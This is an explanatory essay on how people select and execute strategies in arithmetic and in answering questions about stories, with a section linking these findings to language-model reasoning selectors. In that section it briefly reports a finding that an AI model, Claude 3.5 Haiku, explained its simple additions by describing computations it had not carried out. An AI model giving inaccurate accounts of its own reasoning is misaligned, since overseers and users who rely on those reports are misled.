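# Strategy selection in human arithmetic and question answering, and what it implies for the design of AI reasoning

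## Selecting a strategy and executing it: the distinction and the question

Most adults can answer 8 + 6 in more than one way. They may remember that it makes 14. They may count on from the larger number: 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14. Or they may split the 6 into 2 and 4, so that 8 + 2 makes 10 and 10 + 4 makes 14. Psychologists call these methods retrieval, counting and decomposition. Counting and decomposition are both forms of calculation, because the person works out the answer in steps. Children start by counting, and practice gradually builds up the stored answers that make retrieval possible. The older methods stay available, as *Developmental brain dynamics of numerical and arithmetic abilities* stresses, but how often a person uses each method changes with age.

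Since the 1980s psychologists have studied what leads people to use one method rather than another on a given problem. They have asked the same about questions on a story, which a reader may answer by recalling the relevant sentence or by judging what is plausible given the rest of the story. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Factors that Affect Strategy Selection in Question Answering*, a summary of work by the psychologist Lynne Reder, the accepted view had been that people search memory first and compute or infer only as a backup.

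In 1999 Reder and Patrick Lemaire defined a strategy as one or more procedures "for achieving a higher level goal or task", a definition that later papers on arithmetic, including *Within-item strategy switching in arithmetic*, still quote. They added that the person need not be aware of the procedure. *Cognitive Strategies* describes conscious intention as the most controversial issue in defining a strategy, but argues against requiring it, because good readers process a text in sophisticated ways without deliberating, and a strict rule would exclude that processing. It would probably exclude retrieval in arithmetic too, since someone who answers "14" at once has no sense of following a procedure.

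Strategy selection is the process that determines which strategy a person uses on a given problem. Strategy execution is how the person carries out that strategy, and psychologists score it by speed and accuracy. Someone who solves 8 + 6 by counting on from 8 and arrives at 15 has selected counting and executed it badly. If they count correctly to 14 but could have recalled the answer in a third of the time, they have executed the strategy well but selected poorly. Duverne, Lemaire and Vandierendonck, in *Do working-memory executive components mediate the effects of age on strategy selection*, define selection more narrowly, as the choice of appropriate strategies to improve performance. The broader definition used here leaves open whether the selection is good and whether the person makes a decision at all.

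Children learning their multiplication tables show why it is useful to distinguish selecting a strategy from executing it. Lemaire (2010), in *Executive Functions and strategic aspects of arithmetic performance*, describes a study with Robert Siegler in which French second graders took the same kind of test three times in one school year. Their average time per problem fell from 9.9 to 3.3 seconds, partly because they executed each strategy faster. Retrieval time fell from 3.9 to 2.9 seconds, and repeated addition (4 + 4 + 4 for 3 × 4) from 18.8 to 11.8. The children also changed how often they used each strategy. Retrieval rose from 38 to 92 percent of problems, while repeated addition fell from 30 to 6 percent. (On the rest they said they did not know.) A rough calculation from these figures, leaving out the "don't know" answers, suggests that the change in the mix of strategies mattered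 more. The last session's mix at the first session's speeds would give an average of about 4.8 seconds, while the first session's mix at the last session's speeds would give about 6.8. The change in mix does not only reflect better choices, however, because children cannot retrieve products they have not yet learned.

### How psychologists find out which strategy a person used

Researchers can't observe a strategy directly, so they infer it. Their basic measurements are error rate and response time, which runs from the moment the problem appears to the moment of the answer. In Cragg, Richardson and colleagues (2017), *When is working memory important for arithmetic?*, 39 undergraduates solved additions using strategies the researchers assigned. They averaged 830 milliseconds by retrieval, 1,483 by decomposition and 2,377 by counting. Retrieval was also the least accurate, at 90 percent correct,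 compared with 95 percent for decomposition and 97 percent for counting. These are averages, so a single answer after 1.2 seconds could have come from a slow retrieval or a quick decomposition.

Patterns across problems are more informative. If response times rise steadily with the size of the smaller number, the person is probably counting. In a neater example from Lemaire, people reject 4 × 38 = 153 faster than 4 × 38 = 154. Both are wrong, but 153 is odd and the product has to be even, so a person can reject 153 without multiplying.

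The other obvious method is to ask participants how they got each answer. In many experiments they report this after every problem, and the researcher sorts these strategy reports into retrieval, counting and so on. The reports are easy to collect and give a label for every trial, but they must be interpreted with care. Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that an experimenter who records what people say needs at least a rudimentary theory of how they come to say it. Kirk and Ashcraft showed in 2001 that the wording of the instructions can also lead adults to report more retrieval, or less.

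A harder problem is that people may not know which strategy they used. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, argue that adults solve very small sums such as 3 + 2 by counting so quickly and automatically that they mistake it for remembering. Part of their evidence comes from sums in which one number was 1. Response times rose by 28 milliseconds for each increase of 1 in the other number up to 4, but by only 7 milliseconds above that. Chen and Campbell replied in 2018 that the evidence does not justify giving up the retrieval account. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, answered that Chen and Campbell could dismiss the change at 4 only by leaving out the sums that come to 9 and 10. The dispute concerns numbers up to 4, so it does not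 cover 8 + 6. But if the counting account is right, people who say "I just knew it" are mistaken about how they solved some of the easiest problems in the literature.

Researchers also use the dual-task method, in which they deliberately interfere with a participant's arithmetic by adding a second task to do at the same time. Some second tasks use up working memory, the limited capacity for holding and manipulating information during a task. Someone who counts on from 8, for example, needs working memory to keep track of how many steps are done. If performance on the arithmetic drops during such a task, the arithmetic presumably needed working memory too.

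But doing any two things at once slows people down, so Cragg and colleagues ran two versions of the second task. In both, the participants heard animal names through headphones, one every three seconds. In the control version, they clicked a mouse whenever they heard "dog". In the working-memory version, they clicked whenever an animal matched the one before, so they had to keep updating what they remembered. The adults' average times, in milliseconds, were as follows.

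| Strategy | No second task | Click at "dog" | Click at a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 830 | 1,021 | 1,107 |
| Decomposition | 1,483 | 1,675 | 1,858 |
| Counting | 2,377 | 2,612 | 2,812 |

For retrieval, most of the slowdown already appeared in the control version. The memory demand added only 86 milliseconds to retrieval, against 200 for counting, but both increases were about 8 percent of the control time for that strategy. Participants can also keep up their performance on the sums by neglecting the animals, so researchers have to score the second task as well. Here the participants detected the animal targets least well while retrieving, so some of the interference during retrieval may have affected target detection instead of the time taken on the sums.

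When researchers tell people which strategy to use, they can measure only execution. To study selection, they have to let people choose. The choice/no-choice method, which came into use in the late 1990s, compares the same people under both conditions.

### Four meanings of "separate"

Many papers say that selection is separate from execution. This claim can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

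Suppose a pupil looks at 8 + 6, settles on counting within a third of a second, and only then begins to count. Selection and execution are separate in time, but that does not make them separately measurable. An experimenter who records only the moment of the answer gets a total of 2.4 seconds and cannot tell from it when choosing stopped and counting began. People also may not keep to this order. *Within-item strategy switching in arithmetic* is about children who change strategy partway through a problem, and who therefore do some of their selecting after execution has begun.

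Selection and execution can be measured separately if an experiment can score each one. For example, a teacher could let pupils use any method they like on Monday and note which they choose, then have everyone count on Tuesday and time them. A mathematical model can also produce both scores from the same trials. *Uncovering Latent Cognitive, Metacognitive, and Neural Bases of Problem-Solving Deficits in Children* uses such a model to study children with dyscalculia (a lasting difficulty in learning arithmetic). The model estimates how probable each strategy was on each trial, with one set of parameters for selection and another for how efficiently the child executed the strategy. These estimates depend on the model, which includes a selection process by design.

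If the classroom gets noisy, the pupils count more slowly, and because they use whichever strategy is quickest at the moment, they switch to retrieval. The noise therefore changes both of the teacher's scores. If everything that affects one also affects the other in this way, selection and execution can be measured separately but can't be changed independently.

Independent effects are easy enough to imagine. Take a pupil who always looks in memory first. The look takes half a second and brings up an answer with more or less confidence. Above a certain level of confidence the pupil says the answer, and below it the pupil counts. A prize for accuracy leads the pupil to raise the level, so counting becomes more frequent but no faster or slower. A request to count in a foreign language makes the counting slower but leaves the level where it was, and with it the share of problems on which the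 pupil counts. The prize has changed selection alone and the foreign language execution alone. Yet this pupil has no separate chooser. The look into memory that settles the strategy is the very same act as retrieval. (Nor is there any separation in time: when the pupil retrieves, the executing is done by the time the strategy is settled.)

Selection and execution have separate mechanisms if different processes or components carry them out. This is clear when two people divide the work, as when an older sister reads each sum and says "count" or "remember", and the pupil does as she says. It is much harder to establish within one person. *Processes in arithmetic strategy selection* reports a brain-imaging study in which people estimated products such as 36 × 52. In one condition they chose between rounding both numbers up (40 × 60 = 2,400) and rounding both down (30 × 50 = 1,500); in the other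 they used the rounding that the researchers had specified. One would expect extra brain activity during choosing if a separate component made the choice, but also if the same component had more to do.

If the sister takes three seconds over each sum, or has a poor idea of which sums her brother remembers, the two of them do worse than he would alone. So whether a separate selector improves a system's performance is a further question, which none of the four senses settles.

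### Language models and selectors

That further question has become a practical one for people who build language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It produces an answer by adding one short piece of text after another. For 8 + 6, it can output "14" immediately or first write "8 + 2 = 10, 10 + 4 = 14". Each written step becomes part of the text the model continues from, so on harder problems, writing steps can help it reach a right answer it would otherwise miss. Many current models have a thinking mode, a setting in which they write out long reasoning before answering. This takes extra time and computing power.

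Whether a model answers immediately or writes out steps does not show whether it retrieved the answer or calculated it. A model that immediately answers "14" may not have looked up a stored sum, and the same is true of an adult who answers quickly. Asking the model how it got the answer is no more reliable than asking a person. *Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025) cites a finding by Lindsey and colleagues that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its simple additions by describing computations it had not carried out.

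A selector is a part of an AI system that picks a strategy, a mode or a model before the system produces its answer. It may be a small separate program, or the same language model given a preliminary instruction. Ideally it sends 8 + 6 for an immediate answer and a difficult proof to the thinking mode. Whether this saves computing depends on the problems. Suppose that an immediate answer uses 1 unit of computing, long reasoning uses 20 and the selector uses 2, and that the selector never errs. If 80 of 100 problems are easy enough to answer immediately, the system with the selector uses 680 units, while long reasoning on every problem uses 2,000. If only 5 are easy, the selector raises the total to 2,105. A real selector also makes mistakes, and a single model that learned to stop writing once it had the answer might save as much without a selector. Still, a selector could be useful in a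 machine even if the human mind has nothing like one.

AI papers now cite the human findings as grounds for building a strategy selector. Oh's system rates a problem's difficulty, picks one of 20 strategies and then applies it. Oh calls the cognitive plausibility of separating selection from execution "well-established", citing work on question answering, on practice and on arithmetic under working-memory load. Showing that people select a strategy before executing it would separate the two in time. A working-memory load that changed execution but not selection would be evidence that the two can be affected independently. Neither result would establish that they rely on separate mechanisms, and the case for building a selector also needs evidence about machines.

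## Retrieval first, calculation as the backup: models of children's arithmetic, 1972 to 1998

In the 1970s most psychologists thought that first graders add in only one way. Guy Groen and John Parkman proposed in 1972 that children this age always count on from the larger number. Psychologists call this the min strategy, because the number of counts equals the smaller number, or minimum, and they call the theory that children always use it the min model.

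Groen had worked out the idea earlier, in his dissertation. Groen (1967), in *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*, imagined a mental counter that a child can set to some number and then raise one step at a time. There are five obvious ways to add with such a counter. The child can set it to zero and count in both numbers, or set it to the first number, the second, the smaller or the larger, and count in the other one. If setting the counter takes *a* seconds and each step takes *b*, the time to answer is

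*t* = *a* + *bx*

where *x* is the number of steps. On 2 + 6, *x* is 8 for a child who starts from zero, 6 for one who starts from the smaller number and 2 for one who starts from the larger. Over many problems the five procedures therefore predict different patterns of response times.

To test the five procedures, Groen gave 37 first graders the same 55 sums on each of five days and timed how long they took to press a button with the answer. No total was above 9. Starting from the larger number gave the best fit for 20 of the children. With one exception, none of the procedures fitted the other 17. The fit improved when Groen assumed that the children had memorised 1 + 1, 2 + 2, 3 + 3 and 4 + 4. On that assumption, the average times of the 20 children gave *a* = 2.51 and *b* = 0.41, so 8 + 1 should take about 2.9 seconds and 5 + 3 about 3.7. With a few more memorised sums for some children,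 the model fitted about three quarters of the class. The min model therefore included some retrieval from the beginning. The children had apparently found the counting procedure themselves, since their teachers had not taught any of the five.

*On the problem-size effect in small additions* (Barrouillet and Thevenot, 2013) recounts that Groen and Parkman found first graders' times rose by 410 milliseconds with each extra count, while adults' rose by only 20. If adults were counting every time, they would be counting fifty numbers a second, which Groen and Parkman considered implausible. They suggested that adults normally retrieve the answer and count only on the roughly 5 percent of trials where retrieval fails. If adults count at the children's speed, those trials take 410 milliseconds longer per count and the rest take no longer, so the average rises by 0.05 × 410, or about 20 milliseconds.

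This theory already treated retrieval as the first step and calculation as the backup. It also shows that an average may not describe any actual trial, because in this account nobody ever makes a count in 20 milliseconds.

In *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, Suppes and Groen (1967) had given two other reasons for caution about the response times. A child who looks up sums in a mental table could produce exactly the times that the min model predicts, given suitable assumptions about how the child scans the table, and different children might be using different procedures.

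### Five strategies behind one average

Siegler's *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (1987) addressed this problem. Siegler timed kindergarteners, first graders and second graders as they solved simple additions, and asked them how they got each answer. Groen had avoided asking because he thought that questioning children so young might produce useless or even misleading answers.

In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler (1988) found that children reported using the min strategy on only 36 percent of trials. On the other 64 percent, they reported four other approaches, including retrieval, counting from one and decomposition. Most children reported at least three approaches. When Siegler averaged over all the trials, however, response times rose linearly with the smaller number, as in earlier studies, so the averages alone would have suggested that the children were using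 the min strategy.

The children could have been wrong about what they did, so Siegler sorted the response times by the strategy they reported. On trials where children said they had counted on from the larger number, the min model explained 86 percent of the variation in times. On trials where they reported something else, it never explained as much as 40 percent. If the reports had been mostly noise, sorting by them should not have produced such a large difference in fit. This is good evidence that the children used several strategies, but weaker evidence about what a child did on any single trial, particularly when the child claims to have remembered an answer that fast counting could also have produced.

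Suppes and Groen warned about differences between children, but Siegler and Campbell point out in *Diagnosing Individual Differences in Strategy Choice Procedures* that even the same child often uses one strategy and then another a few minutes later. Adults mix strategies too. In work by LeFevre and colleagues (1996), cited by Barrouillet and Thevenot, adults reported retrieval on more than 80 percent of small additions, but on only 47 percent of larger ones that were not doubles such as 7 + 7.

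The more errors young children make on a problem, the more often they use a visible strategy such as counting on their fingers. Macmillan's *Young children's strategy choices in (a) addition, (b) subtraction, and (c) multiplication*, a textbook figure based on Siegler's data, shows, for example, that four- and five-year-olds usually retrieve the answer to 2 + 2 but usually count for 4 + 3. This policy is sensible because counting is slow and they need it most where their memory is poor, but it is less obvious how a four-year-old manages to follow it.

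### How a failed search leads to counting

Siegler and Jeff Shrager had offered an answer in 1984 with a computer simulation known as the distribution-of-associations model. It assumes that a child's memory links each problem to several candidate answers, some of them wrong, and that each link has a strength. A child just learning to add might connect 5 + 3 with 6, 7 and 9 as well as with 8. The distribution is peaked if one answer has nearly all the strength, and flat if several answers share it.

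At the start of a problem, the program sets a limit on the number of searches and a confidence criterion, the minimum strength an answer needs for the program to state it. It then draws one answer from memory. The probability of drawing an answer is its strength divided by the total strength of all the answers to that problem. If the drawn answer is stronger than the criterion, the program states it. Otherwise it searches again, and if it reaches the limit without stating an answer, it counts instead.

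This example uses invented strengths for two children solving 3 + 4. Each child's strengths add up to 1, so each strength is also the probability of drawing that answer.

| Candidate answer | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked distribution | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Flat distribution | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Suppose both children have a criterion of 0.28 and allow themselves three searches. For both, only 7 is strong enough to state. The child with the peaked distribution draws 7 with probability 0.80 on each search, so all three searches fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. This child retrieves the answer on 99.2 percent of trials and counts on the other 0.8 percent. The child with the flat distribution draws 7 with probability 0.30, so all three searches fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. This child retrieves the answer on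 65.7 percent of trials and counts on the other 34.3 percent. With a limit of one search, the two children would retrieve the answer on 80 and 30 percent of trials, respectively.

The criterion matters even more for the second child. At 0.5, no answer in the flat distribution is strong enough, so the child always counts, while the first child behaves as before. At 0.22, the wrong answer 6 is also strong enough. The second child now counts on only 9 percent of trials, but says "6" from memory on 41 percent and "7" from memory on 50 percent. Two children with identical memories can therefore select strategies quite differently, and the less cautious one answers faster but makes more errors.

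The program tries retrieval first, and the result determines the strategy. It therefore needs no separate selector to rate 3 + 4 as hard in advance or to compare the effort of counting with the effort of remembering. It counts more often on hard problems because their distributions are flatter. However, the model assumes that children search memory on every problem, and Reder objected that people do not always try retrieval first.

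The model also explains how the peaks form. Whenever the program states an answer, right or wrong, it strengthens the link between the problem and that answer. The distribution therefore becomes peaked if the counting is accurate and flat if it is sloppy. Siegler notes that, oddly, children who count better stop counting sooner, because correct answers build up in memory and retrieval takes over.

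Multiplication provides some evidence for this. Children who work out 8 × 4 by repeated addition sometimes add one 4 too few or too many and get 28 or 36, or slip in the adding and get 33. These are also the most common kinds of error when children retrieve products and when adults answer under time pressure. Problems that third and fourth graders calculate accurately also tend to be the ones they retrieve accurately. That fits the model, but it doesn't prove that the calculation errors caused the retrieval errors. Barrouillet and Thevenot cite Hamann and Ashcraft's (1986) finding that school textbooks give less practice on additions with larger numbers. Lack of practice could make the same problems hard to calculate and hard to remember.

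### Keeping a record of each strategy

The 1984 program could explain when children count, but not how they choose between ways of counting. Kindergarteners and first graders use the min strategy much more often on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5, where they more often count from one. A failed memory search can't explain this difference, because it leads to counting on both problems.

Siegler described a more general program in 1988, and he and Shipley presented the Adaptive Strategy Choice Model in 1995. The 1995 model added records of how fast and accurate each strategy has been, both on each particular problem and over all problems. The program updates these records each time it uses a strategy, and combines them to calculate the strategy's strength. For a new problem, it uses only the overall record.

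Retrieval is now one of several competing strategies, and the probability of choosing a strategy is its strength divided by the total strength of all the strategies. If the program chooses retrieval but the answer it draws falls below the confidence criterion, it chooses again. Suppose that on some problem the min strategy, counting on from the larger number, has strength 6, counting from one has 3 and retrieval has 1, and that retrieval produces an acceptable answer 30 percent of the time. The program then picks retrieval first on 10 percent of trials and has to choose again on 7 percent. Overall, it uses the min strategy on about 65 percent of trials, counts from one on 32 percent and retrieves the answer on 3 percent. On most trials it never searches memory for the answer, so the newer model avoids the commitment Reder objected to.

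The track records also explain the difference between 9 + 1 and 5 + 5. The min strategy needs one count on 9 + 1 and five on 5 + 5, while counting from one needs ten on both. But young children find it harder to count on from an arbitrary number than from one. Suppose each count from an arbitrary number takes two and a half times as long. The min strategy then takes as long as 2.5 easy counts on 9 + 1 and 12.5 on 5 + 5, compared with ten for counting from one. A program that keeps records will come to choose the min strategy on the first problem and counting from one on the second, until retrieval replaces both.

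Unlike the 1984 program, this one chooses a strategy before executing it. Its selector is simple and picks at random, with odds weighted by past results. Siegler stresses that its choices improve without any "explicit, metacognitive governmental process", meaning an overseer that thinks about strategies. Over time, execution also affects selection. If something makes a child's counting slower, the record for counting gets worse and the child will count less. Later researchers developed this idea into theories in which people select strategies using learned estimates of their benefits and drawbacks.

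Under these rules, the program would hardly ever try a new strategy, because a new strategy has no track record. Siegler therefore gave new strategies "novelty points", a temporary bonus that shrinks as the program gains experience with them, on the grounds that people like to exercise abilities they have just acquired. The bonus was also a workaround, because the program could not invent strategies itself.

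### Discovering new strategies

To see how children discover the min strategy, counting up from the larger number, Siegler and Eric Jenkins found nine four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing it. They gave the children seven problems a day for about thirty sessions, filmed them and asked after every problem how they had solved it. Seven of the nine discovered the strategy, some within five sessions and others only after twenty-five. Some realised that they had found a new and better method, but others did not notice, and even said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number.

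Problems such as 24 + 3 and 2 + 23, which are tedious to solve by counting from one but easy to solve by counting on, helped most. Within two sessions of first seeing such problems, children went from using the min strategy on 15 percent of counting trials to using it on 65 percent. They kept using it when the researchers returned to ordinary problems like 7 + 4.

Crowley, Schrager and Siegler (1997), in *Strategy Discovery as a Competitive Negotiation between Metacognitive and Associative Mechanisms*, argued that neither metacognitive nor associative mechanisms could account for such findings alone, because children's methods vary too much for a purely deliberate process and too systematically for a purely associative one. In *SCADS* (1998), Shrager and Siegler described a simulation that combines the two. The simulation keeps the earlier strategy records and adds a limited supply of attention.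 An unfamiliar strategy takes up most of that attention, but it needs less with practice, and the program can then use the rest to look for shortcuts.

For example, a beginner may solve 3 + 5 by counting out three fingers, then five fingers, then all eight from one. Once this is routine, the program can detect that it counts the same fingers twice and drop the repetition. Before trying the shortened procedure, the program checks it against a sketch of what any addition must do, which is to include both numbers in the total. The program therefore discovers strategies without trial and error and without having failed first. Shrager and Siegler list these two features among at least eight resemblances to children's behaviour. The program also resembles children in finding the same strategies in the same order, and in applying a new strategy narrowly at first and more widely after challenging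 problems.

The simulation's eight resemblances to children's behaviour are impressive, but Shrager and Siegler built it to explain behaviour that psychologists had already observed. It shows that fairly simple processes are enough to produce that behaviour, but it doesn't establish whether children use them. The check on new procedures is the closest thing to an overseer in this line of models, but it only determines which strategies enter the repertoire. The model still selects a strategy for a problem like 3 + 5 by weighted random choice.

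### The Small Math Model

In 2025, Shrager returned to the 1984 model with Roussel Rahman and rebuilt it as a small neural network that borrows some components from language models (Rahman and Shrager, 2025, *A Small Math Model*). The network receives two numbers from 1 to 5 and an instruction either to count up or to add. It represents each number as a list of values that it adjusts during training, and a gate controls how much weight each number gets under each instruction. It outputs a probability for every possible answer, and these probabilities replace the strengths in the original model.

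The network also measures confidence differently. The 1984 program checked the strength of the one answer it had drawn, while the network's confidence depends on how spread out the probabilities of all the answers are. This spread is measured by entropy, the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the answers, where *p* is the probability of each. For the invented distributions above, entropy is about 1.0 bits for the peaked one and 2.2 for the flat one. With a cut-off of, say, 1.5 bits, the network would state its answer in the first case and count in the second. It still has to attempt recall to produce the probabilities, so that attempt again determines whether counting follows.

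Finger-counting relies on the network's ability to count up, which the network also has to learn. When the network's confidence in counting is low, the program gives it the next number, as a parent might. The program then uses the result of finger-counting to train the network in direct recall. Rahman and Shrager trained counting from the start and introduced addition at different points in different runs.

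Accuracy in addition stayed flat at first and then rose quickly, while finger-counting increased to a peak and then disappeared as recall improved further. On 3 + 4, the network's early answers tended to be 3 or 4, the numbers in the problem, or 5, the next number in the counting sequence. Other early answers were scattered around 7 because of counting mistakes. After 50,000 training cycles, nearly all the probability was on 7. When addition training began too early, the network's poor counting interfered with learning to add, though further training soon made up for it.

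The early errors are probably the most interesting result, because the network learned the biases from counting through practice, whereas Siegler and Shrager had put them into their program by hand. The rise and fall of finger-counting is less surprising, because Rahman and Shrager supplied the finger-counting procedure and the rule for falling back on it. A network that counts when its confidence is low will count less as its confidence rises.

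The Small Math Model has only the same two addition strategies as the 1984 program, recall and finger-counting. It updates a confidence value for each strategy after every problem, and these values influence later choices, which is a step towards the track records of the 1990s. But because it has only one way of counting, it cannot reproduce the contrast between 9 + 1 and 5 + 5. Rahman and Shrager leave adaptive choice among several strategies, and eventually the discovery of new ones, for later work. They hope the approach will give large language models a better sense of number, but they have not yet tried it on one.

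## Choosing how to answer a question, 1982 to 2001

Siegler and Shrager's 1984 program always searches memory before it counts. Two years earlier, Lynne Reder had published evidence that people do not always search memory first when they answer questions about a story. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, give an example: "Did the heir to the hamburger chain love his wife?" A reader can search memory for a sentence that stated the answer, which Reder calls direct retrieval, or judge whether it is plausible that he did. Both strategies work if the story mentioned the heir's feelings, so the reader can choose between them. Otherwise, only a plausibility judgement will produce an answer.

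The choice depends partly on how long ago the person read the story. Connell and Keane (2004), citing Reder's 1982 paper *Plausibility Judgments vs. Fact Retrieval* among others, describe plausibility as an efficient substitute for direct retrieval once memory of the exact words has faded. In *Sentence Memory*, Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues tested readers after delays of up to four days and reported that memory for the wording decayed at a different rate from memory for other aspects of the text. So a reader who has forgotten the sentence about the heir's marriage may still remember enough about him to judge whether it is plausible.

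Switching strategies can make answers faster, as an example with invented times shows. Suppose a memory search takes 1 second and a plausibility judgement takes 1.6. Just after reading a story, 90 percent of searches succeed, so someone who searches first and judges plausibility only when the search fails takes 1 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 1.16 seconds on average. A few days later only 30 percent succeed, and the same policy takes 1 + 0.7 × 1.6 = 2.12 seconds, about half a second longer than judging plausibility immediately. Even someone who always searched first would judge plausibility more often as they forgot the story, because more searches would fail. The two policies therefore differ more in how long answers take than in how often people judge plausibility.

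### Recent success, advice and familiar words

Reder's 1987 paper, *Strategy Selection in Question Answering*, reports experiments that changed people's strategies by means other than forgetting. Spehn and Reder (2000), in *The Unconscious Feeling of Knowing*, describe the experiment on the effect of recent success. Participants read a series of stories and judged whether statements about them were plausible. For one group, the stories had explicitly stated 80 percent of the plausible items and contradicted 80 percent of the implausible ones with a sentence that differed by one critical word, so participants could usually answer by finding the right sentence in memory. For the other group, both figures were 20 percent, so this search usually failed. In the last four stories, both figures were 50 percent for everyone.

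Reder inferred the strategies from response times. People who search for an exact match should answer faster when the story contained one, while people who judge plausibility without searching first should benefit less. The two groups' response times followed very different patterns, and Reder concluded that the 80 percent group relied more on direct retrieval. The patterns became very similar on the last four stories, so people had evidently adjusted to the new odds within a few stories.

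With the invented times above, this adjustment is sensible. Searching first takes an average of 1.32 seconds when 80 percent of searches succeed and 2.28 seconds when 20 percent do, while judging plausibility alone takes 1.6 seconds. But the result doesn't quite prove that anyone skipped the search. A person in the 20 percent group might have started a search on every question and learned to abandon it sooner, much as Siegler and Shrager's program would with a lower limit on searches.

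When asked, participants reported no awareness of their strategies, of what proportion of the statements had appeared in the stories, or of any change in that proportion. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Cognitive Illusions and Misinformation Effect*, a later summary of Reder's research, they assumed that they always tried to search for the answer first, which was the theory Reder was arguing against. Reder's group has since found the same quick adaptation without awareness in many other tasks. Spehn and Reder concede that participants might have been briefly aware of the change and forgotten it by the end, but they doubt that something so brief should be called conscious.

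In another experiment, Reder told people which strategy was more likely to work, and this advice changed how likely they were to search memory. The advice came before the question, so its effect can't have depended on how well the search for that answer was going. Singer's (1990) review of the field, *Answering questions about discourse*, accordingly counts instructions and delay as extrinsic influences on strategy selection, and the familiarity of the fact as an intrinsic one. In *Overreliance on inefficient computer-mediated information retrieval*, Weis and Kunde (2023) found that simple advice about when to use which strategy counteracted people's habit of looking things up on a computer when memory would have served them better.

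The third influence was the wording of the question. In experiments that Reder published in 1987 and 1988, participants first judged how common various words were, and some of those words later appeared in general-knowledge questions. Psychologists call this advance exposure priming. In what became known as the game-show task, participants then had to say very quickly whether they could answer each question, like a contestant who has to hit a buzzer before answering. They said yes more often when they had recently seen words from the question, although they were no more likely to recall or recognise the answer.

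This influence is specific to one question, unlike a run of successful retrievals or a piece of advice. Something about the question, apparently not the answer itself, made people think they knew the answer.

### Does choosing come before answering?

Reder also timed people when they simply answered and when they reported which strategy they would use before answering. Schunn and colleagues report that the total time was the same in both cases. If people chose a strategy only because the experimenter asked them to, reporting it first should have made the total time longer. Schunn and colleagues therefore consider the result consistent with the claim that choosing a strategy is a natural part of answering.

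This result is weaker evidence that people finish choosing a strategy before they start to execute it. Suppose someone takes 2.4 seconds to answer outright, or 0.8 seconds to report "I'll recall it" and another 1.6 to recall it. They may spend 0.8 seconds selecting a strategy and 1.6 retrieving the answer. Or they may carry out a single memory search lasting 2.4 seconds, reporting after 0.8 seconds that recall looks promising because a few relevant details have come to mind, and then continuing the search. Either way, the totals are equal. Pressing a button or speaking to report the choice should also take a little time. If the totals are still equal, people must make up that time somewhere, perhaps by continuing to search while they respond.

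Other evidence suggests that the steps overlap. Singer's review divides question answering into stages in which people encode the question, categorise it, select a strategy, search memory, compare what they find with the question and respond. Singer admits that this oversimplifies. In *Parallel Processes During Question Answering*, Robertson and Weber (1990) measured how long people spent reading each word of a question. When the type of question was apparent early, people read it more slowly but answered it faster. As Robertson and Weber argue, people seem to do some of the work of answering while they are still reading. Response times measured from the end of the question leave out that work.

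### Familiar questions or half-remembered answers?

Reder explained the early choice by a rapid feeling of knowing, a sense that the answer is in memory. A person searches memory if the feeling is strong, and tries another strategy or gives up if it is weak. Koriat (1995), in *Our Knowledge of Our Own Knowledge*, gives the example of being asked for the phone number of Woody Allen's parents, to which most of us can reply "I have no idea" without searching. Giving up quickly can also be a good use of time. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, points out that students in a timed test do better to spend their minutes on questions they can expect to get right.

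A judgement made before the search helps only if it is easier than the search. Schunn and colleagues call this a "computational conundrum" and suggest that it may be why most theorists had assumed that people always try retrieval first. The judgement would have to use information that is quicker to find than the answer.

In 1965 the psychologist J. T. Hart proposed that people have a special monitor that detects whether an item is in memory, even when they can't recall it. Koriat compares the monitor to a computer directory, which lists the names of files without their contents. A computer that doesn't find a name in the directory can report "file not found" without searching the disk. On this theory, which psychologists call trace access, the feeling of knowing comes from directly detecting the answer that the person can't recall.

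Reder argued that people instead judge whether they know an answer by how familiar the question is. The theory is known as cue familiarity, because the words of the question are the cue for recall. It explains why priming those words raised the feeling of knowing without improving memory for the answer. Schwartz and Metcalfe replicated the effect in 1992 with judgements made after people had failed to recall an answer. Priming the answer generally did not change the judgements.

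Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim tested the idea in 1993 by having people learn two lists of word pairs and then try to recall the second word of each pair when given the first. When people could not recall a word from the second list, they gave higher feeling-of-knowing ratings if its cue word had also appeared in the first list. Repeating the response words did not raise the ratings. If people were detecting the answer in memory, repeating the answer should have mattered at least as much as repeating the cue.

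Asher Koriat offered a different explanation, called accessibility, in which the feeling of knowing comes from whatever fragments turn up during the search. Koriat gives the example of trying to recall an author's name at a conference. The letters W, N and possibly S came to mind, and from these and some other details a friend concluded that the name must be Wason. The name was actually McKellar, which contains none of the three letters. If fragments of a wrong name can produce a strong sense of knowing the right one, that sense doesn't prove that the right one can be recalled.

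Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, tested this more systematically. People studied a nonsense string of letters, recalled as many letters as they could, and rated their chance of recognising the whole string among similar ones. Their ratings rose with the number of letters they recalled, right or wrong. For a given number of letters, ratings were also higher when the letters came quickly. The ratings still predicted recognition fairly well, with a correlation of 0.55 in one experiment, and the number of letters recalled did about as well, at 0.58. Koriat argues that most of what comes to mind is correct, so the amount is a useful guide even though people can't tell which pieces are wrong.

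How much comes to mind is a poor guide to whether a person knows the answer when most of it is wrong. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) reports that no Israeli participant correctly named the US state where Yale University is located, and 42 percent gave a wrong answer, spread over at least nine states. Those who gave no answer estimated a 45 percent chance of recognising the right one, but recognised it only 8 percent of the time.

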